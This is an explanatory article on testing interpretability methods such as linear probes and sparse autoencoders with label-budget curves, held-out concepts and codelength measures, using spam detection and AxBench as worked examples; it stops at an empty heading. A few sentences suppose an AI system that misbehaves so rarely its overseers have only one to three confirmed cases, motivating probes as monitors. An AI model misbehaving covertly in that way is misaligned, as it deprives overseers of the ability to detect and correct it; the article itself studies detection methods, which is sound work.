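# Label-budget curves and held-out concepts as tests of interpretability methods

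## Why a fully labeled test cannot tell interpretability from supervised learning

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. A common test of an interpretability tool uses a named concept, meaning a property of a text or image such as "is spam" or "mentions a bridge". The tool has to detect the concept from the network's internal state, or change that state so that the concept appears in the output. Supervised learning, which fits a classifier to examples that people have labeled, can do both. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the tool has captured something about the network or has only learned from the labels.

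To distinguish between these explanations, researchers cap the number of labels, plot performance against it, or test on concepts they withheld until the method was final. All three protocols address a weakness of tests with plentiful labels. Spam detection is a simple example of this weakness.

### Detecting spam from activations

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, ran emails from a public spam dataset through Google's model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations after layer 20. Averaging an email's token vectors, or keeping only the last one, gives a single vector $x$ of a few thousand numbers. The task is to tell from $x$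 alone whether the email is spam.

A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to predict a label from a language model's activations. Most probes are linear. They compute a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ is a constant. Logistic regression, the standard way to find $w$ and $b$, converts the score into a probability and chooses the values that make the training labels most probable. Training the probe does not change the language model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

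A simpler probe, difference-in-means, takes the average activation of the spam emails and subtracts the average of the ordinary ones:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this calculation as requiring no learning. That is true in that nothing needs optimizing, but the calculation still depends entirely on the labels to determine which average each email belongs in.

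The two probes can point in different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*, using an example that is easy to adapt to spam. Suppose the model also has a direction for text in capital letters, which is not perpendicular to the spam direction, and emails vary in their use of capitals whether or not they are spam. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to cancel the interference from the capitals direction, which helps it classify similar emails. Difference-in-means still points along the spam direction because the capitals average out.

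Researchers often compare probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a spam probe, this is the probability that it gives a random spam email a higher score than a random ordinary email. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a cutoff score above which an email counts as spam, and it doesn't change merely because spam is rare in the test set.

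### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Training a probe requires labels, but training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE learns a large dictionary and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a small one-layer language model, and much of the field followed.

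An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, or dictionary item. In a common design, $\sigma$ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so most latents are inactive on any given input. Training penalizes the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ and the number of active latents. The SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for the spam task has 16,384 latents, of which about 400 are active at a time.

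In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue for sparsity on the grounds that a body of text spans a huge number of concepts while any one sentence contains very few. If the SAE has to describe each input with only a few latents, each latent may come to represent a single concept. Their examples include latents for the Byzantine Empire and for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia. Latents do not come with names, so researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate a latent most strongly and ask it for a description. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) accordingly treat an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels", which is a useful way to think about it here.

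An SAE probe puts labels back in. The usual recipe comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of 113 detection tasks. For the spam task it goes as follows:

1. Run every training email's activation through the encoder.
2. For each latent, compute its average value on spam and its average value on ordinary mail.
3. Keep the $k$ latents for which the two averages differ most.
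4. Fit a logistic regression to those $k$ numbers.

Kantamneni and colleagues mostly set $k$ at 16 or 128. Tyagi and Heimersheim set it at 1,024.

People want to use these tools for steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. With a probe direction $w$, this means replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With an SAE, one can instead fix the value of a chosen latent, decode the result and add back the error $x - \hat{x}$, which preserves whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Successful steering along a spam direction should make the model's answers read like junk mail while keeping them fluent and on topic.

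### Why plentiful labels favor the ordinary probe

Suppose now that someone has ten thousand labeled emails and compares an SAE probe with an ordinary probe on fresh emails of the same kind. The encoder computes the latents from $x$ and from nothing else, so they cannot contain information about spam that $x$ lacks. In information theory this is the data processing inequality. If $y$ is the true label and $I$ stands for mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), then

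$$I(y; z) \le I(y; x)$$

In practice the latents usually hold less information than the activations, because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect and may drop some of what marks an email as spam. Peng and colleagues give this loss as a reason SAEs do worse than simpler methods at detection.

This argument is incomplete because information can be present without being usable. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the raw computer code of the same image. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone who needs to recognize the lion and run. Similarly, an SAE might discard a little information but put the rest in a form that a linear classifier can use.

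Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give this worry a precise form. A network can pack more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, at the price of some overlap. A boundary that is straight in the space of concepts can then become curved in the space of activations, where a linear probe cannot follow it. They work through a case with a million concepts of which 100 are active at once. Recovering the concepts takes roughly 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, and a typical model, with around 4,000, falls between the two. So there is no guarantee that a linear probe on the activations reaches the best possible score, however many labels it has. (SAEs do not escape criticism in the paper either: it faults them for learning poor dictionaries.)

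But nothing restricts supervised learning to straight lines. The full formula for an SAE probe's score is

$$s(x) = c + \sum_{i} v_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ selected latents. This is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its only peculiarity is that SAE training settled the inner weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ before anyone brought in a spam label. A supervised learner can take the same network and fit all of its weights to the labels. The best network it could find is at least as good as the best SAE probe, since the SAE probe is one of the candidates. Training does not always find the best candidate, but with enough labels it should come close.

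With few labels, however, a learner with thousands of free weights can fit accidental patterns in its sample, which is called overfitting. Weights fixed sensibly beforehand may protect against this. An SAE therefore gives a classifier an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. This bias helps most when there are too few data to determine the solution. Kantamneni and colleagues call the SAE's bias "marginal given a large, balanced dataset", so they looked for an advantage under harder conditions.

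Hardly any outcome of a fully labeled comparison would therefore count for or against the SAE as an interpretability tool. We should expect the ordinary probe to win because probes are supervised and SAEs are not, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out in a 2025 research update. A tie may only mean that both methods had all the labels they needed. Even a win for the SAE probe would be weak evidence, because the most likely explanation is a poorly chosen baseline, such as a linear probe on a task with a curved boundary. In that case, a better supervised learner should close the gap.

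### Labels inside the interpretability method

Another problem with crediting the SAE for a good score is that the SAE probe is itself a supervised learner. It uses labels both to choose its latents and to weight them.

Reducing the probe to a single latent does not fully solve this, because someone still has to choose that latent from 16,384. If they choose the one that best separates labeled spam from labeled ordinary mail, they are doing supervised learning over 16,384 candidate classifiers, even though the resulting detector has no fitted weights. One of the SAE methods evaluated in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) chooses the latent this way, taking the one with the highest AUROC on labeled examples.

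The same goes for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen match latents to the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange give their posts, discard rare tags, and then steer with the best matches. They call the pipeline supervised. This may well be the sensible way to use an SAE, but the result depends on both the dictionary and the labels, and the final score does not show how much each contributed.

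### What interpretability methods are supposed to add

If raw accuracy with unlimited labels is the wrong thing to measure, we need to know what interpretability methods are supposed to do better than supervised learning. Their advocates claim two advantages.

One is sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level of performance with fewer labels. This matters most where examples are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim consider an AI system that misbehaves so rarely that its overseers have only one to three confirmed cases to learn from. An email provider has a milder version of this problem when a new fraud first appears. If an SAE already has a latent for "urges the reader to claim a prize", a few examples might be enough to identify it, whereas an ordinary probe has to learn a direction in thousands of dimensions from the same few emails.

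The other claimed virtue is generality, meaning that a method works on new concepts without redesign. A spam probe cannot find mentions of bridges, but a trained SAE's dictionary can be reused for each new concept. A hypernetwork (a network that outputs the parameters of another component) is meant to be similarly general, producing a probe or steering vector for a concept from a description such as "mentions a bridge". But logistic regression is also general in a sense, because the same code can fit a probe for any concept if someone supplies the labels. An interpretability method would be distinct if it could handle a new concept with few or no labels and without its designers adjusting it.

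Peng and colleagues defend SAEs differently, arguing that they are most valuable for discovering concepts that nobody thought to name, for example by showing which properties of a headline predict clicks. A test that begins with a named concept does not measure this, so a poor result on one does not refute their argument.

Generality across concepts is easy to confuse with robustness to a shift in inputs, but a method could have either without the other. Tyagi and Heimersheim also apply their email-trained probes to text messages. This tests robustness, because the concept is still spam. Using the same method to detect mentions of bridges would test generality.

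Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can pick up: noise peculiar to the training sample, spurious correlations that hold throughout the training distribution but break outside it, and the true signal. More labels of the same kind remove the noise but not the spurious correlations. If most spam in an email collection ends with an unsubscribe link, ten thousand more emails from that collection will only confirm the pattern, and it will still fail on text messages. Smith and colleagues had hoped that a probe built on a few meaningful SAE latents would be less prone to such mistakes. That benefit would not depend on labels being scarce, so the argument that ample labels erase an SAE's advantage does not apply to it, and it has to be tested separately.

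### The three protocols

Each protocol takes away something that supervised learning relies on. With a label cap, evaluators compare methods at a fixed label budget (the total number of labeled examples of a concept that a method may use, including for selection and tuning), which tests sample efficiency at that budget. With a label-budget curve, they repeat the comparison at many budgets and plot test performance against budget, which can also show where an advantage at small budgets disappears. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), for instance, uses budgets from 1 to 256 labeled documents per class. With held-out concepts, evaluators freeze a method's code, settings and selection rules before they reveal the test concepts, which is meant to test generality. A test on held-out concepts generally needs a label cap as well, because logistic regression will work on almost any new concept with enough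 labels.

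## How a label-budget curve is drawn and read

A label-budget curve is what machine-learning researchers usually call a sample-wise learning curve. Each point on it stands for an average, because a probe trained on eight emails will do well or badly depending on which eight. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, a large database of such curves, define the height of the curve at budget $n$ as the expected result over all the training sets of that size that one might draw. For a score where higher is better, this is

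$$a(n) = \mathbb{E}_{D_n}\big[\text{score of the method trained on } D_n\big]$$

Evaluators cannot average over every possible training set, so they estimate $a(n)$ from a few chosen at random. Most of the rules for drawing the curve are meant to make comparisons reliable despite this small sample.

### Drawing the curve

An evaluator comparing an ordinary spam probe with an SAE probe first chooses the label budgets, spacing them evenly on a log scale, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 labeled emails. The spacing widens because two more labels can change a probe a lot when it has only 2 but hardly matter when it has 102. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) spaces 20 training-set sizes this way between 10 and 50,000. Yan and colleagues used eight sizes per doubling, because a coarser grid can miss places where a curve temporarily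 gets worse.

At each budget the evaluator draws a random set of labeled emails and gives exactly the same set to both methods. A lucky draw of typical spam helps both and an odd draw hurts both, so much of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{Var}(a_A - a_B) = \text{Var}(a_A) + \text{Var}(a_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a_A, a_B)$$

For example, suppose each method's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05 across draws, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.9 when they share subsets. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.022. With separate subsets it is 0.071, so the evaluator would need ten times as many draws for the same precision.

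The evaluator then repeats the procedure with new draws. Tyagi and Heimersheim used ten draws for their spam probes, and Whitney and colleagues used eight for an image task and four for a larger language task. Repetition matters most at the left end of the curve, where one unusual email may be half the training set.

Any labels used to choose a setting, such as the strength of the penalty on a probe's weights, must count toward the budget. Tyagi and Heimersheim fix such settings in advance for their main results, but in a supplementary analysis they tune them on a separate labeled pool that their horizontal axis leaves out. Preprocessing can also leak information. Yan and colleagues point out that researchers measuring how much data a task requires should not rescale the features using the full dataset, since someone with only eight examples could not do that.

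Every method should be tested on the same test set, at every budget and for every draw. The test labels don't count toward the budget as long as nobody uses them to choose anything. Because the test set is fixed, the spread between draws reflects only chance variation in the training sample. If the test set is small, a few unusual emails in it could favor one method at every budget, and the error bars would not show this.

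Finally, the evaluator subtracts one method's score from the other's within each draw and reports the average difference at each budget, with its uncertainty. Published curves often show a band of one standard error. With five draws, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the average, so a difference shown with the narrower band can look far more certain than it is.

### Area under the curve

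Readers usually want one number from the curve. An invented example shows how much depends on which number they take. Two methods have these average test scores:

| Labels | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Method B | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Method A scores higher with few labels and method B with many. If we join the points with straight lines on a log scale, the curves cross at about 20 labels, where both methods score 0.84.

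One common summary is the average height of the curve over the base-two logarithm of the budget, which we can call the log-area. For budgets $n_1, \dots, n_J$ with average scores $a_1, \dots, a_J$, it is

$$\text{log-area} = \frac{1}{\log_2 n_J - \log_2 n_1} \sum_{j=1}^{J-1} \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2}\,\big(\log_2 n_{j+1} - \log_2 n_j\big)$$

Here the logarithms are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so each of the three intervals has width 2 and the total range is 6. Method A gets $(1.50 + 1.66 + 1.76)/6 = 0.82$ and method B gets $(1.34 + 1.64 + 1.82)/6 = 0.80$. By this measure, A is more sample-efficient.

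But that verdict depends on the range of budgets. If the evaluator had started at 8 labels instead of 2, B would have won, 0.865 to 0.855. The scale of the axis matters too. On a linear axis from 2 to 128, the stretch between 32 and 128 labels takes up about three quarters of the width, and B wins, 0.88 to 0.86. A log axis gives every doubling equal weight, which suits a question about scarce labels, but using one is still a choice about which budgets matter.

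### Labels needed to reach a target

The log-area compares the curves vertically, by score. We can also compare them horizontally, by asking how many labels each method needs to reach a target score $\tau$:

$$n_M(\tau) = \min\{n : a_M(n) \ge \tau\}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{n_B(\tau)}{n_A(\tau)}$$

A label ratio $R$ above 1 means that B needs more labels than A. Whitney and colleagues call the quantity $n_M$ the ε sample complexity, and define it with a maximum loss ε in place of a minimum score. Reading between the measured budgets on the log scale gives the following for the example:

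| Target score | Labels A needs | Labels B needs | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 4.6 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 0.84 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.88 | 64 | 32 | 0.5 |
| 0.92 | more than 128 | 81 | below 0.63 |

At a target score of 0.76, method A needs 4.6 labels and method B needs 8. At 0.88, A needs twice as many as B. The claim "A is more sample-efficient than B" therefore has no meaning without a target score or a range of budgets. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, the same method wins at every target and over every range, although the size of its advantage can vary. If the curves cross, the winner depends on the target, so an evaluator who chooses the target after seeing the curves can make either method win.

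A label ratio is easy to understand, and researchers often use one informally. For example, Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write extra spam emails from a handful of real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUROC by an average of 0.026 for their five best probes. They describe this gain as roughly equivalent to doubling the number of real examples.

Ratios are also unreliable where the curve is nearly flat, because a small error in the score becomes a large error in the number of labels. Between 32 and 128 labels, method A gains only 0.02 per doubling. If its scores are off by 0.02, it could need 32 or 128 labels to reach 0.88 instead of 64. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) shows how common this problem is. It fits a smooth S-shaped function to 492 learning curves and estimates the training-set size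 at which each probe has made half of its eventual gain. The estimate is meaningless for 68 curves because they are flat, and for a third of the rest, the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten. A claim that one method needs half the labels of another is therefore hard to assess without an interval around the ratio.

Averaging the horizontal gap over all the scores that both methods reach avoids relying on a single target. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) does this for two ways of adapting a language model to a classification task, one using a written prompt and the other a newly added classifier. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt-based method needed on average 3,500 fewer data points to reach the same score. That figure uses the best run at each training-set size, and where a larger set scored lower than a smaller one, it carries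 forward the smaller set's score. Taking the best of several runs favors methods whose scores vary more between runs, so the study also reports the advantage using the mean. Averaging differences in label counts rather than ratios gives most of the weight to high scores. In the invented example, A needs 3.4 fewer labels at a score of 0.76 and 32 more at 0.88.

All these horizontal measures work best when adding labels never lowers performance. Yan and colleagues found a statistically significant violation of the usual expectations in about 14% of their curves, where either performance fell somewhere as data increased or the gains did not steadily diminish. The rate was 5% for logistic regression, 8% for a classifier that assigns each example to the class with the nearer average (a close relative of difference-in-means), and 38% for linear discriminant analysis. These curves come from tabular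 data, so the rates for activations may differ. If a curve rises past the target and falls back, the smallest sufficient budget is misleading, and the evaluator should show the whole curve.

### Codelength

Minimum description length probing produces a single number in a different way, by treating learning as data compression. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activations for a set of examples, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is almost zero when $p$ is close to 1, 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, and 6.6 bits when $p$ is 1%.

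Bob does not have a trained probe to begin with. In the version called online coding, he and Alice train one as they go:

1. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any help from a probe, at a cost of $\log_2 C$ bits each, where $C$ is the number of classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, using the same code and random seed, so that they end up with identical copies.
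3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to send the next block of labels more cheaply.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at labels $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total cost is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 C - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Each probe has to predict labels it has not yet seen, so a probe that merely memorizes its training set gains nothing.

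A method that learns from few labels gets a short code because it starts saving bits early. Suppose 128 spam labels are split into blocks that end at 2, 8, 32 and 128, and two probes eventually need 0.2 bits per label. The quick probe reaches that rate after training on 8 labels, and the slow one only after 32. Until then, each uses one bit per label, the same as guessing. The quick probe's code is $8 + 120 \times 0.2 = 32$ bits long, and the slow probe's is $32 + 96 \times 0.2 = 51.2$ bits, although the two would score the same if tested only after training.

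Learning more weights also takes more bits. Grünwald writes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that, under standard conditions, a model that learns $k$ parameters from $n$ examples needs roughly $\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n$ more bits than the best fixed model of the same kind. For 10,000 labels, this is about 106 bits for 16 weights and 850 bits for 128. The approximation requires $k$ to be much smaller than $n$, so it does not apply to a probe with thousands of weights and a handful of labels.

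Voita and Titov show what codelength adds to accuracy by testing probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. In one task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech. In the other, each distinct word was randomly assigned a tag, so the probe could succeed only by memorizing the assignments. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones, because the probe needed many more examples to memorize them. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while codelength never did.

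*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses the measure to evaluate interpretability methods that score the words in a prompt by their importance to a model's answer. A probe uses the highest scores to predict whether the model answered from the supplied text or from its memory. Fewer bits per answer mean a more informative explanation.

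Codelength has two drawbacks for comparing methods on few labels. First, every label counts equally, so the large budgets dominate, as they do on a linear axis. Voita and Titov's last block contains half of the data. Second, even the smallest budget can be large. Their first block contains only 0.1% of the data, but that is about 950 labels in the part-of-speech task. To measure learning from a handful of labels, an evaluator would have to keep the whole dataset small.

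The other drawback is that codelength penalizes overconfidence severely. In the extreme case Grünwald gives, a predictor that assigns zero probability to something that then happens has an infinitely long code. A probe trained on two emails can easily assign probabilities that are far too extreme, even if it ranks new emails quite well. AUROC would not reveal this problem, since it depends only on the ranking. One method can therefore have a lower AUROC curve than another but a shorter codelength, because its probabilities are better calibrated.

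### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues object more generally that codelength, like accuracy at a fixed budget, depends on how many labels the evaluator has, so a larger dataset can reverse the ranking.

They illustrate this with a task in which each input is a string of $d$ bits and the label records whether a certain subset of those bits has an odd sum. One representation is a noisy copy of the label that is right 90% of the time, and the other is the raw string. The noisy copy gives 90% accuracy immediately and never improves. The raw string is nearly useless at first, but soon after $d$ examples a learner can identify the subset and make no further mistakes. An evaluator who tests with only a few labels will therefore recommend the noisy copy, even to people who may have enough labels to do better with the raw string.

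The best representation also depended on the number of labels in tests with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, features from a network trained on photographs, and an eight-number summary from an autoencoder trained on the digits without labels. The autoencoder's summary had the lowest loss with 60 labeled images (0.70, against 0.88 for the photograph features and 1.54 for the pixels) but the highest with 31,936 (0.13, against 0.05 for the photograph features and 0.10 for the pixels).

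In their view, the opposite extreme of assuming unlimited labels does not help. Mutual information makes this assumption, and the data processing inequality prevents a representation from ever scoring higher than the raw data on this measure, however many labels the representation saves.

Their alternative is to fix a tolerance ε, meaning a loss low enough to count as solving the task, and to add up only the loss above it. If $\ell(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ labels, the surplus description length is

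$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\ \ell(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

Once a probe reaches the tolerance and stays there, further labels add nothing to the sum.

We can see the difference by changing the slow spam probe so that it eventually uses 0.15 bits per label, while the quick one still uses 0.2. With 128 labels, the quick probe has the shorter code, at 32 bits against 46.4. With 1,280 labels, the slow probe has the shorter code, at 219 bits against 262. Each probe's surplus at a tolerance of 0.2 is the same for both dataset sizes. The quick probe exceeds the tolerance by 0.8 bits on each of its first 8 labels, for a total of 6.4 bits, and the slow probe exceeds it by the same amount on each of its first 32, for a total of 25.6.

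A fixed tolerance also keeps evaluators from declaring a winner too early. With 60 digit images, none of the three representations reached the chosen loss of 0.1, so the only result was that each needed more than 60 images. With the larger dataset, the photograph features needed 3,395 images and the pixels needed 31,936, while the autoencoder's summary still did not reach the target.

This solves the problem of dataset size, but the ranking now depends on ε. At a tolerance of 0.15, the quick spam probe never succeeds, so its surplus grows without limit, while the slow probe's surplus is 27.2 bits. Whitney and colleagues suggest that researchers set ε to the loss of a large model trained on all the raw data, and that practitioners base it on the requirements of their application. They accept that accuracy at a fixed budget may be the right measure for someone whose data will never grow. This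 applies to an overseer with three confirmed cases of misbehavior and no prospect of more.

### A recent curve for sparse autoencoders

*Beyond Token Scale*, from September 2026, follows most of this procedure. It compares five kinds of SAE, all trained on activations from the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over the same billion tokens. Two are token-level and encode the activation at each token separately. The other three encode the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighboring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both.

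The task is to assign scientific papers to one of eight fields, such as economics or statistics. For each SAE, the researchers fit a logistic regression to its latents using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 or 256 labeled papers per field, so the total budget runs from 8 to 2,048 labels. They use five random draws, give every SAE the same papers and keep the test set and the regression's penalty fixed. Within each draw, they subtract the score of BatchTopK, a token-level SAE, from each SAE's score. They plot the average difference with a band of one standard error.

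They summarize each curve by its log-area, divided by 8 because there are eight doublings between 1 and 256 labels per field. Half of that range lies at or below 16 labels, so the measure emphasizes small budgets. But the budgets are unevenly spaced. The jumps from 16 to 64 and from 64 to 256 each cover two doublings, so the accuracy at 64 labels alone carries a quarter of the total weight.

Cross-Chunk has the largest log-area of the five and the highest accuracy on papers from 2023 or later, at 82.9%. This makes sense because the SAE is trained to predict one passage from a neighboring one. Neighboring passages usually share a subject but not their exact wording, so the SAE should favor latents for the subject, which determines a paper's field.

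The error bands show how much the result varies across five draws of labeled papers. Each curve comes from a single trained SAE, so the bands don't show how much retraining the SAE would change the result. The shared penalty may also affect some SAEs more than others, because its effect depends on the size of a latent's activations, which can differ between designs. The penalty has a large influence on the result when there is only one labeled paper per field.

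More importantly, the curve can't show whether SAEs save labels, because all five methods on it are SAEs. The study uses the original activations as a baseline for document retrieval, but its classification experiment compares only SAE latents. An easy baseline to add would be a logistic regression on each paper's average activation, with the same labeled papers and test set. If that probe's curve lay below Cross-Chunk's, the SAE would have saved labels, but if it lay above all five, even Cross-Chunk, the best of the SAEs, would do worse than the probe. The published curve is compatible with either result, so it is evidence only about which SAE design suits a classifier with few labels.

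## What counts as a label

An evaluator who adds the missing probe to that comparison must also decide what to count on the horizontal axis. Labeled papers or emails clearly count, but a method can also get information about a concept when someone uses labels to pick its latent, describes the concept in a sentence, or asks another language model to make up examples. If the evaluator doesn't count this help, the method's curve shifts to the left, and the method seems to need fewer labels than it does.

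A useful test is whether someone has to supply the same thing again for every new concept. Suppose a method needs $n$ new labels for each concept, plus $F$ labels that serve all of them. If it handles $C$ concepts, its cost per concept is

$$n + \frac{F}{C}$$

The second term shrinks as $C$ grows, so an evaluator should list the two kinds of label separately.

### How AxBench supplies its labels

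AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, illustrates most of these counting problems. Wu, Arora and colleagues built it from descriptions of SAE latents, such as "biographical information about a person". It covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, and each of these four settings has its own list of 500 concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 short training examples, half with the concept and half without. This cost less than one cent per concept, so the 72,000 examples for one setting cost less than five dollars.

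These are the detection scores for five methods, averaged over the four settings, on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*:

| Method | What it is given for each concept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent matched by description | The description | 0.695 |
| Bag of words | 144 labeled texts, no activations | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by labels | 144 labeled texts | 0.917 |
| Prompted language model | The description | 0.929 |
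| Difference-in-means | 144 labeled texts | 0.942 |

Both SAE methods use a single latent from the same dictionary, so the gap between 0.695 and 0.917 comes entirely from how each method picks its latent. More than half of the second method's margin over chance depends on labels. The gap also suggests that the descriptions are a poor guide to what the latents detect. The language model wrote its texts from the descriptions, so if a description is slightly wrong, the benchmark tests the latent on the wrong concept.

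Difference-in-means uses the same 144 texts as the label-chosen latent and scores 0.025 higher. So at this budget the dictionary gives no advantage in detection, even though every concept in the test came from an SAE latent.

The bag-of-words classifier classifies a text only by which words it contains. It nearly ties with the label-chosen latent on average and beats it in two of the four settings. A language model asked to write about debugging will probably use words like "debugger", which the classifier can pick up. An AUROC of 0.917 on AxBench is therefore little evidence that a latent has captured anything about the network. Difference-in-means beats the bag-of-words classifier by 0.028, which roughly measures how much access to activations helps on these texts.

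An appendix to AxBench also has a label-budget curve for ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction per concept and uses it for both detection and steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained it on between 6 and 144 examples for ten concepts, with three random seeds. The curve helps someone decide how many examples to collect for ReFT-r1. But they drew no SAE curve beside it, so readers can't tell whether the SAE, which does worse than ReFT-r1 with 144 labels, would do better with 6. Adding one would take little work, because the SAE is already trained and only the choice of latent has to be repeated on each smaller set.

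### Later changes to the standings

By April 2026 the detection table still had only its original entries. The steering table, which uses a language model's ratings from 0 to 2, had changed a good deal. HyperSteer, a hypernetwork that produces steering vectors, led with an average of 0.917, and prompting had 0.894. But HyperSteer's average covers only two of the four settings. Prompting scores 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer's lead there is about 0.014.

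SAEs have also improved at steering. A version that first filters the latents scores 0.508 on the two settings with the larger model, where difference-in-means averages 0.24 and the original SAE method 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen's supervised pipeline brought SAE steering close to LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model with few extra weights, but it still performed worse than prompting. The pipeline only considers tags that appear on at least 50 posts, so each concept has at least 50 positive labels.

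In AxBench, the texts with and without a concept answer different instructions. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) took each instruction that already had an answer with the concept and generated a second answer without it, giving 72 matched pairs per concept. They needed the pairs for a new training objective, which raised a simple steering vector's score to 0.720. This is well above ReFT-r1's 0.543, but the comparison combines the effects of a better objective and different supervision.

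### Positive and negative examples

Few people would dispute that positive examples count as labels, but they can disagree about whether a method uses them. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on concepts with many values, such as animals or countries. For each method, it lists requirements such as labels, negative examples and the source of the data. It lists principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, as needing no labels. But to study animals, PCA needs a set of texts that someone knows are about animals. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) lists PCA on AxBench as using positive labels.

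Each classification makes sense for its own benchmark. In the animal task, a label identifies which animal a text mentions, and PCA doesn't use those labels. A label budget should count the texts as labels, because someone has to recognize the concept to collect them.

Negative examples are harder to classify. The case for leaving them out is that one set can serve every concept. If the same 72 ordinary texts served all 500 concepts in one AxBench setting, they would add only $72/500 = 0.144$ labels to the cost of each. For a rare concept, nobody even has to check them. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of random texts happen to contain the concept. The average activation of the random texts is then $(1-\pi)\mu^- + \pi\mu^+$, and subtracting it from the average of the positives gives

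$$\mu^+ - \big[(1-\pi)\mu^- + \pi\mu^+\big] = (1-\pi)(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

A difference-in-means probe can use unchecked text as its negatives with almost no loss in AUROC. If the positives accidentally included in that text resemble the labeled ones, the result is, on average, a shorter version of the ordinary difference-in-means direction, and shortening a direction does not change its AUROC.

The argument for counting negatives as labels is that the most useful ones are specific to the concept. A text that manipulates data structures but never mentions JSON is a good negative for "references to JSON objects" but has no special use for other concepts. Matched pairs like those of Wu, Yu and colleagues are also specific to the concept. Someone has to know the concept to write them, and write new ones for the next concept.

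A negative example counts toward the label budget if anyone wrote or checked it for this concept. A shared pool of random text need not count, provided every method may use it.

### Labels used for selection and tuning

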